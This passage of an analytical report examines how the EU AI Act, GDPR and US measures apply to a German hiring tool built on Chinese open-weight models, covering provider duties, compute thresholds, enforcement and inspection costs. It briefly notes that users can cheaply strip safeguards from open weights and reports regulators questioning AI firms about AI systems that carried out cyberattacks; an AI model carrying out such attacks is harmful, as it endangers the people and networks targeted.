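The firm might save more than €240,000 by skipping the tests, so the fine alone may not deter it. But the authorities can also order the firm to take the tool off the market, which would cost it most of its revenue. Large employers have their own reasons to refuse a tool that lacks the required paperwork.

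### How a customer becomes a provider

Companies further down the chain can take over the German firm's duties. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a French staffing agency sells the German tool as its own. The agency becomes the provider, although the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. If a Spanish customer retrains the tool to score video interviews, that is probably a substantial modification, which would make the customer the provider of the changed version.

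The easiest way for a company to become a provider by accident is to change a system's purpose. Suppose an insurance company runs Kimi K3 as an office assistant for drafting emails, which is not a high-risk use. A manager then uses it for a high-risk task by pasting in thirty CVs and asking for the best five. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing from a British law firm, notes that the Act doesn't settle whether simply using a system for a new high-risk purpose changes its purpose. If it does, the insurance company now has all the duties of a provider.

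The original provider normally has to help the new one, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Slaughter and May see a degree of legal fiction in this arrangement, because many of a provider's duties assume knowledge or control that a user may lack. A company that runs open weights has more control than the customer of a closed service, since it can freely test, retrain and log the model, but it still doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

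### Systems that operate from outside the EU

The German firm falls under the Act because it sells in the EU, and its European customers fall under it because they are located there. Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). If a recruitment agency in Shenzhen uses AI on its own servers to rank candidates and emails the list to a factory in Munich, the agency has duties under the Act.

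EU lawmakers added this rule partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. Read literally, it could also cover a single AI-generated item from China, India or the United States that somebody shares on social media in the EU, an example given by Slaughter and May. The Commission has since written that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself bring a foreign company under the Act. A company may need more than a sentence in its terms of use to show that European use was unauthorised.

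The rule on output concerns systems, so it doesn't make Moonshot responsible for every ranking that a Kimi-based tool produces. Moonshot instead comes under the Act by placing a model on the EU market. A developer can do this from anywhere in the world, even without charging for the model. The Commission counts the first upload of the weights to a public site as placing the model on the market if people in the EU can download them there.

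The Act is much easier to apply to the Shenzhen agency in theory than in practice. A German authority is unlikely to learn how the agency made its list unless the factory discloses it or a rejected applicant complains. The authority could then put pressure on the factory, which is within its reach.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the German firm at the end of 2026. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act and took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For those inside products that EU safety law already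 covers, the date is August 2, 2028.

Companies had asked for more time partly because they lacked the technical standards meant to show them how to comply. These were still missing in September 2026, Slaughter and May report, and the Commission had published only a draft of its guidance on which systems are high-risk. Lawmakers considered starting the duties only once the standards were ready, but chose fixed dates. The deploying company could therefore be bound by the duties in December 2027 without standards to follow.

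A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the German firm launches its tool in mid-2027 and doesn't change it, the firm could keep selling it in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Replacing Kimi K3 with a newer model would probably end the exemption. Since Chinese developers publish better weights every few months, a firm that wants to stay competitive can't rely on the exemption for long.

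Other laws protect applicants in the meantime. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A ranking that recruiters almost always follow looks similar.

German equality law also prohibits hiring methods that put older people at a disadvantage without good reason, even if the employer did not intend this. It therefore covers careless employers who would not be liable under the Texas act. But compensation is modest. An applicant who would not have got the job anyway can receive at most three months' salary, and must first suspect discrimination in order to claim it. The AI Act would add testing before the harm occurs.

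### What Moonshot must do

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

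Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and need no representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The Act defines open source differently from many software developers. The provider must publish the weights, the architecture (the model's internal design) and information on how to use the model, but need not publish the training data. The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment.

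The Commission does not accept a licence that limits a model to research or requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission. The licence for Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, requires only that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". This requirement seems closer to crediting the author, which the Commission allows.

If the German firm chooses a small open-source model to save money, this exemption means the Act doesn't require the developer to explain how the model works or what its limits are, beyond basic information on its use. The firm then gets less help than it needs, although its own duties remain the same.

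A provider loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant impact across the EU. The provider must then provide the documentation and, if it is based abroad, appoint a representative. Article 55 also requires it to test the model, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. Protection against theft has little effect when anyone may download the weights, and the provider has to reduce risks before publication.

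The Act presumes that a model can pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, out of a total of about one trillion, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. This gives

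6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

which is under a third of the threshold. If the number that Kimi K3 uses per token grew in proportion to its total of 2.8 trillion, to about 90 billion, the model would cross the threshold with roughly 18.5 trillion tokens of training data. That is only a fifth more than Kimi K2 had, so Kimi K3 is probably above the line. The threshold also counts other work that improves a model, such as fine-tuning.

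A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of foreseeing that it will. It may argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from its compute. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from this category, although they can count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk. That refusal is especially sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

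Like California's threshold, the EU's can miss capable models that took little compute to train. In spring 2025 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged this problem in the case of DeepSeek, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Slaughter and May raise a related problem with distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities, but the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total.

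The Commission can deal with such cases by designating a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data and number of users. Somebody has to evaluate the model, but the Commission can do this without the developer's help if the weights are open.

### How much fine-tuning creates a new model provider

The German firm has changed Kimi's weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would also become a model provider only if the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

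If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

Suppose each of the firm's 100,000 applications contains 2,000 tokens and the firm trains the model on all of them three times. That makes 600 million tokens. Even if the model used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, which greatly overstates the work, the total would be

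6 × (2.8 × 10^12) × (6 × 10^8) ≈ 10^22

The firm's modification used about 1/330 of the compute that would make it the provider of a modified model with systemic risk. It is also below the lower threshold for other general-purpose models. Moonshot therefore remains the provider of the model, and the firm is still the provider of the ranking tool that uses it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, but it expects the number to grow.

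If a firm's changes exceeded the threshold, it would have to document only those changes and the data it used for them. For a systemic-risk model, it would also take on the Article 55 duties for the modified version.

The compute test works well for the ranking tool but badly for safeguards, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of its training compute. The Commission could argue that whoever removes them has significantly changed the model's systemic risk and is therefore the provider of the modified version, regardless of the compute used. The guidelines allow that argument because the one-third test is only an indication, but they don't mention the case. The Commission would also have to find the person, who may have uploaded the files under a pseudonym.

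### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers try to avoid the Act by keeping their models out of Europe. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, published the weights of the language model Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025. The licence begins by stating that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In those places, it forbids people to use, modify or distribute the model, or to use its outputs.

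If a developer first supplies its model outside the EU to a company that then builds it into a system for the European market, the developer normally still counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and that exclusion covers the use of its model inside other companies' European products, the company that brings the system to Europe becomes the provider of both the system and the model.

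Tencent's wording seems to meet this test, but Meta's terms for Llama 4, an American open-weight model from 2025, probably do not. They bar companies based in the EU from using the model's multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, but let people in the EU use finished products that contain them. An American company could therefore sell such a product in Germany with Meta's permission, and Meta would probably remain responsible for the model.

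If the German firm replaced Kimi with Hunyuan-A13B, it would be using the model without permission. Tencent could try to sue it, although courts have not settled how far copyright protects weights. The firm might also have the duties of a model provider. In that case, it would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen and document a training process that took place inside another company. It could not rely on the open-source exemption because of Tencent's restrictions.

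The firm might have one defence, which is that Tencent is itself the provider. The firm downloaded the weights in Germany, and the guidelines treat publicly uploading a model that people in the EU can download as placing it on the market. On this view, Tencent supplied the European market whatever its licence said. Tencent would answer that it had forbidden use in Europe as clearly as it could. The guidelines don't say whether a written exclusion is enough or whether the developer must also block downloads from Europe.

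A careful European company will choose another model, so the exclusion works quite well against commercial use and costs Tencent almost nothing. It does not stop people in Europe from downloading the weights for private use, and it relieves Tencent of the duty to assess what those people might do with them.

### What the Commission can do to a developer that ignores it

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce risks. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

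The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have a representative in the EU and their documentation in order. Mätzler's company works as such a representative, so it benefits from this expectation.

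Some of the requests concerned the security of the most advanced models. The Commission also asked more than thirty companies how they comply with copyright rules, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, declined to name the recipients, so Chinese developers may be among them. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been questioned about AI systems that had carried out cyberattacks. The only enforcement known so far is questioning, and none of the companies named is Chinese. Italy relied on data protection law when it acted against DeepSeek in 2025.

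If the Commission writes to Moonshot about Kimi K3 and gets no reply, it can send a second request and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv. Meanwhile, the Commission can download the weights and evaluate the model itself, which it could not do with a closed model. If the tests show a serious systemic risk, it can require Moonshot to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fine the company again if it refuses.

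For a developer with annual revenue below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. The Commission can have a fine collected anywhere in the EU, but a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce it. If Moonshot has no money or property in Europe and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will have to pay, the expected cost of the maximum fine is €750,000. The representative gives the Commission an address to write to but doesn't hold the developer's money, and Moonshot could fail to appoint one.

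Alibaba has far more to lose. Its group revenue was about 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, 3% of which is roughly 30 billion yuan, or more than $4 billion. It also sells cloud computing in Europe and wants to keep customers such as Siemens, so it has good reason to take the Commission's threats seriously.

A developer may also see little benefit in cooperating. Huxiu reports that no Chinese model developer had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, although about 190 organisations had. Huxiu argues that Chinese companies that commit to European rules to expand there may invite Chinese restrictions on sending advanced weights abroad, while those that don't face higher compliance costs in the EU and have no influence on its rules.

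The Commission has more control over services than over weights. Moonshot also offers Kimi as a chatbot, and the AI Office directly supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and the model. EU product safety law lets authorities order internet companies to restrict access to a website if the site poses a serious risk and nothing else works. Such a block would stop most Europeans from using Moonshot's chatbot but would leave the German firm's ranking tool running.

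### Copies that people have already downloaded

The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as stopping its further supply, and recalling it as getting it back from deployers or putting it out of use. It has no separate definitions for models. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot could delete its own uploads, and Hugging Face would probably remove other copies on request. Moonshot could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

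An order against Moonshot would not automatically bar the German firm from using its copy. A national authority could act separately against the ranking tool if it found that the tool endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A model that is dangerous because it helps hackers may be harmless inside a program that only ranks CVs, so the authority might reasonably leave the tool alone.

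If the flaw did matter for hiring, the authorities would need to find every product that contained the model. China requires products built on registered models to carry a notice naming the model, but the EU database of high-risk systems has no specific field for it. The authorities would therefore have to request technical documentation from one company after another. This would lead them to the German firm, whose documentation has to mention the pre-trained model it used. They would not find an employer who had downloaded Kimi K3 and quietly sorted CVs with it, unless an employee or applicant reported it.

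## The cost of supervising AI uses in the EU

National authorities do most of the enforcement of the AI Act's rules on uses. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, explains how responsibilities are divided. Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

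The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, supervises the German firm that sells the ranking tool. The agency has been responsible for AI systems and complaints about them since July 29, 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Data protection authorities have their own powers over any tool that processes personal data, including every CV-ranking tool. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on a German data protection site, argues that these authorities usually matter more to companies using AI than the Federal Network Agency does. That is certainly true of hiring tools until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

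### Inspecting a product built on downloaded weights

Many inspections will begin with a complaint, which anyone may file. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals essential to enforcement. After a complaint, an authority can demand the provider's documentation, data sets and source code. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, adds that inspectors may see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and the documents and data have proved insufficient. CMS doubts that most authorities could interpret the code. In the German firm's case, the code would explain little about the tool's behaviour, which comes mainly from the weights.

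The firm can give an inspector its bias tests, its logs and a description of its fine-tuning, but not an account of how Moonshot trained Kimi. If Kimi K3 counts as a systemic-risk model, the Act requires Moonshot to write one. The inspector can ask the AI Office for information about the model, and the Office has thirty days to supply what is relevant. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a complaints channel for companies that build on other developers' models, which the German firm can use to complain to the Office about Moonshot. Both routes fail if Moonshot doesn't answer. For a smaller open-source model, the account may not exist, because the Act exempts the developer from writing it.

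The inspector then has to test the model to learn what the documents would have shown. Open weights make this easier, because the authority can run the firm's exact copy on its own machines, use the logs to repeat a disputed ranking, and run the same CVs through the original Kimi to see whether the fine-tuning introduced a bias. But this takes people who can run a very large model and design a fair test, and they are expensive to hire.

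If the bias comes from the original model, other companies' products may share it. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that the Act doesn't require the developer of a model below the systemic-risk level and the companies that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents. A Spanish inspector might therefore repeat work that a German one had already done, although market surveillance authorities must inform each other of measures they take. Meyers and colleagues propose a shared system for reporting incidents in a standard format.

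### Authorities and staff

Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2, 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. A month after it, only seven of the 27 were on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025), and the board that coordinates national authorities had postponed a meeting because so many governments were late. By March 2026 eight were on the list, and three of those eight had not yet formally adopted their designations at the national level.

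The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, instead counts countries that have designated both kinds of authority. On June 17, 2026, it found nine. Twelve more had made partial progress, such as a draft law, and six had designated nobody. Germany's law brings the total to at least ten, although it is doubtful that Denmark should be included. The institute counts Denmark because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain.

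A designated authority may still have few people to do the work. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that supervision would need 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each country already had, or 27 to 675 across the EU. Few governments have published how many staff they have assigned. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reports that the German government plans no further posts in the part of the Federal Network Agency that deals with digital services and platforms. The agency has taken on several new digital laws, including the AI Act, and now has far fewer staff than it is calculated to need.

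The AI Office is also small. Its enforcement unit had 36 people when its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September and found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). These officials supervise developers and won't inspect ranking tools, but national inspectors depend on them for information about the models inside those tools.

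### What data protection authorities manage to do

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives some idea of what to expect, because it too relies on national authorities to supervise a huge number of organisations. The Commission's 2024 review reported that these authorities together received more than 100,000 complaints a year. They had opened over 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and imposed more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion.

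Ireland's authority accounted for about €2.8 billion of that, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. In 2025 it fined TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, another €530 million.

Small companies are much less likely to be investigated. The 20,000 investigations were spread over about five and a half years, or roughly 3,600 a year. The EU has around 1.5 million firms with at least ten employees. Even if every investigation had concerned a different one of those firms, only about one in 400 would have been investigated in a given year.

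In 2024 the French authority, with just under 300 staff, received 17,772 complaints, carried out 321 inspections and imposed 87 sanctions worth about €55 million. That is roughly one inspection per employee, and since most employees do other work, an inspection must take much less than a year of one person's time.

### What compliance costs companies

Companies pay to comply whether or not anybody inspects them. The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

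Critics thought these figures far too low. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank opposed to much of the Act, calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The study behind the Commission's estimate put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000 and of maintaining it at about €71,000 a year. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which helped write that study, replied that many companies already have such a system and wouldn't have to pay for it again.

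Both sides may be right about different companies. A medical device maker already has a quality management system, but a software firm with forty employees may not. The Act lets companies scale the system to their size, so the German firm should pay less than €193,000, though probably much more than the Commission's average.

### Many inspections or one examination

A government could instead examine each powerful model once, before its release. To compare the costs, let *N* be the number of high-risk deployments of a model in the EU, *s* the share that authorities inspect each year and *c* the cost of an inspection. The annual cost of inspecting uses is

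*N* × *s* × *c*

No authority has published the cost of inspecting an AI system. If we assume an inspection takes one person three months, at €80,000 a year for salary and overheads, *c* is €20,000. This assumption fits the French figures.

The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives a rough ceiling for the cost of examining a model. The institute has about £66 million a year and tested more than thirty models in its first two years. If it had spent its whole budget on testing, each model would have cost around £4.4 million, or €5 million. The true cost is lower because the institute also does other research.

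At these prices, examining one model costs as much as 250 inspections. The table shows the annual cost of inspections for different values of *N* and *s*. These values are assumptions, except the lowest share, which is close to the GDPR rate for firms with at least ten employees.

| High-risk deployments of the model | 0.25% inspected | 5% inspected | 20% inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €25,000 | €500,000 | €2 million |
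| 5,000 | €250,000 | €5 million | €20 million |
| 20,000 | €1 million | €20 million | €80 million |

Whether inspecting uses costs less than examining the model depends on the share of deployments inspected. At the GDPR rate, inspections cost less even with 20,000 deployments, but only because 19,950 of them go unchecked. If 20% are inspected, inspections cost more than the examination once the model has more than 1,250 deployments.

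Inspecting a low share of firms also weakens deterrence. If the German firm breaks the rules, has a 5% chance of being inspected each year, and would always receive the maximum fine of €240,000 when inspected, its expected fine is €12,000 a year. That is about what the Commission estimates compliance costs for one system, and far less than the cost of a new quality management system. With a 0.25% chance of inspection, the expected fine falls to €600 a year.

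Complaints make companies that treat people badly more likely to be inspected than random checks alone would suggest. But rejected applicants seldom know how a tool ranked them or anyone else.

The total number of deployments is also uncertain. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, or about 300,000 firms. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If a tenth of the 300,000 firms each have one high-risk deployment, there are 30,000 across all models. Inspecting 5% of them would cost €30 million and require 375 full-time staff for 1,500 inspections. That staffing is within the Commission's 2021 range, though near the top if the same staff must also answer complaints, write guidance and supervise the banned uses. Human oversight of the 30,000 deployments would cost the companies using them €150 million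 to €240 million a year, so companies would bear most of the cost of regulating uses, rather than governments.

The cost of examining releases also grows with the number of models. Ten examinations a year at €5 million each would cost €50 million. A government could never afford to examine every modified version on Hugging Face, so it would have to choose the few most capable models and accept that somebody may later change them.

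### Regulators that already inspect these sectors

Supporters of use-based regulation can object that this calculation counts work that governments already do as a cost of AI supervision. Bank supervisors check how banks decide on loans, and medicines agencies check medical products. They know the companies and have the right to enter their offices. If such an agency adds an AI check to a visit it would make anyway, the extra work may be a few days rather than three months.

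*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 30 European countries and found that two thirds distribute enforcement powers among existing authorities. Finland, for example, has given them to its energy, transport and medicines agencies, among others. CMS counts around 2,000 authorities because it includes every body that enforces EU product rules, even Greece's recycling agency. Few of these are likely to employ anyone who can test a language model.

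The objection is strongest for banks, whose supervisors already review the statistical models that banks use to measure risk. It is much weaker for hiring, because labour inspectors mostly deal with issues like safety and working hours, and Germany's federal anti-discrimination office advises people but can't inspect or fine an employer. The Federal Network Agency doesn't have long experience with recruitment software, so the German firm's tool would probably need something close to a full inspection.

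Existing agencies are often short of staff as well. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed data protection authorities for a 2024 report and found that most lacked the people and money for their existing duties. An inspector who spends a week on a ranking tool has a week less for other cases, even if the government's budget doesn't change. Overlap with existing rules also reduces the benefit of the new ones. Slaughter and May asks whether the Act adds enough protection in heavily supervised fields such as insurance and credit scoring to justify the extra burden.

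Supporters argue more convincingly that an examination before release can't replace checks on uses. Testers who measure whether Kimi K3 can break into computer networks don't learn whether a German firm's version marks down older applicants. The bias might come from the firm's own data, which didn't exist when Moonshot finished the model. Even a government with full control over releases would need somebody to check hiring tools, so that control wouldn't save the whole cost of the checks.

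An authority could inspect all 30,000 high-risk deployments without finding anyone who uses Kimi for hacking, because the Act's inspectors visit companies and leave criminals to the police. Money spent on inspections therefore protects against careless or dishonest businesses, while an authority can learn about the most dangerous things a model can do by paying to examine model releases.

Examining a model once can also make many inspections cheaper. If the AI Office tested Kimi K3 for common biases and security flaws and shared the results, national inspectors could concentrate on what each company had changed. If this saved €5,000 per inspection, a €5 million examination would pay for itself after 1,000 inspections. The Office would need more staff to run such tests. An examination after publication would also come too late to keep the weights private.

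## Restrictions on Chinese models in Italy and the United States

The AI Act's rules on hiring tools are the same for American, European and Chinese weights. Some governments have also acted against Chinese AI specifically. Italy, South Korea and Germany used privacy law against one company's chatbot, and American politicians have proposed rules that would apply to a model because it is Chinese.

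### The Italian order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On January 28 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this answer in an order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025). The GDPR covers a foreign company that offers a service to people in the EU, and people in Italy could use the chatbot.

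The Garante found several breaches. DeepSeek had not answered the Garante's main questions, had no representative in the EU and published its privacy policy only in English. The policy did not give a legal ground for each use of personal data. It also showed that DeepSeek stored the data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of the GDPR's security requirements.

Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power to order DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. A chatbot with user accounts can hardly serve anyone without processing personal data, so the order effectively banned DeepSeek from serving them. Disobeying the order is a crime in Italy and can also bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

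The order achieved less than its wording suggests. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores when the Garante issued the order, so if the Garante caused this, it did so with its questions of January 28. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek cannot be accessed on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*, the app still seemed to work for Italians who had installed it. The website also stayed open, and the order did not require internet providers to block it.

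DeepSeek's chatbot was still accessible in Italy almost a year later. On December 10, 2025, officials at the Italian competition authority asked it in Italian how it was, and it replied (AGCM, 2025). The authority had opened a separate case in April because it thought DeepSeek did too little to warn users that the chatbot can invent facts.

DeepSeek cooperated in this second case, although it had told the Garante that it was not in the Italian market. It attended a hearing and promised to display permanent warnings in Italian, provide Italian terms of use to visitors with Italian internet addresses, and work on reducing the errors themselves. AGCM accepted these promises and noted that this would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site for a single country. A third Italian authority, the communications regulator AGCom, argued that the matter belonged to it under the EU's Digital Services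 Act.

The Garante had also announced an investigation in its press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It does not appear to have published a final decision.

### What the order left alone

The order concerns only the service that DeepSeek itself runs. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its models, which anyone may use and modify, as the German blog datenschutz notizen pointed out in an article on the case. Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 model on its Azure cloud on January 29, the day before the order. The order did not prevent a company in Milan from renting R1 from Microsoft or running it on its own machines.

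This makes sense under privacy law because when the Milan company runs the weights itself, its customers' data stay in Milan and DeepSeek receives none of them. The company has its own duties under the GDPR, and the Garante can inspect it like any other company.

The weights could still raise a privacy problem if DeepSeek unlawfully trained them on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in December 2024 that a company deploying someone else's model should make an appropriate check of whether it was trained this way. Authorities can therefore question the Milan company about its choice of model, but they cannot recall the weights.

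South Korea won more concessions from DeepSeek with a milder measure. In February 2025 its Personal Information Protection Commission persuaded the company to suspend new downloads of the app while officials examined it. Existing users could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of April.

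In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop its unlawful transfers of data to China or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms to assess such reports but not to agree with them. App stores can restrict access to the app but not to the model's weights, which people can download elsewhere.

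### American bans on government devices and in procurement

American governments began by restricting the devices they own. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on January 31, 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same within two weeks. Such bans are easy to enforce because an employer can control what its staff install on its phones and laptops. The bans stop officials from typing confidential material into a Chinese app on those devices but do not restrict anyone else.

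Procurement rules also bind companies that sell to the government. In April 2025 the House select committee on China recommended barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported. That December, Congress adopted part of this recommendation in the annual defence law, which required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it to carry out defence contracts.

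The False Claims Act helps enforce a procurement ban without requiring officials to inspect contractors. A contractor that falsely certifies that its product contains no banned model can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. In the deterrence formula, the damages raise the penalty and the reward raises the chance of detection.

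### Proposals that would affect private companies

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison sentences of up to twenty years. The bill did not become law, but read literally, it could have applied to a student who downloaded DeepSeek's weights at home.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings instead of a ban. The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. The list mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, though the article claims that adding the laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025,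 but Hugging Face's engineers could still run its GLM 5.2 model when they investigated the attack on their systems.

The Commerce Department can also block technology from hostile countries. In 2024 it used this power to bar Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling its products in the United States or updating existing copies. It did not penalise people who kept using the software, and didn't need to, because antivirus software soon stops being useful without updates. Model weights keep working without updates, so a similar order against Moonshot would have much less effect on companies that already had Kimi.

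In November 2026 the administration was considering a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear how much support the plan had. Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). None of these measures would forbid an ordinary company to use Kimi.

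### The House investigation

The most detailed evidence on how American companies use Chinese weights comes from the joint House report of November 20, 2026. Two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, wrote the report. They began their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere and added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

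ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal professionals, reports that the DoorDash letter asked for seven categories of documents, the first covering every Chinese model the company had evaluated or used since January 2025. DoorDash cooperated, as Airbnb and Anysphere did, although it could have refused because the letter was not a subpoena. The House Committee on Homeland Security says the investigators also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academics.

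Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The public learned that Anysphere's Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model only when an independent developer recognised it.

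Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so an investigator who looked for payments to China would have missed both companies.

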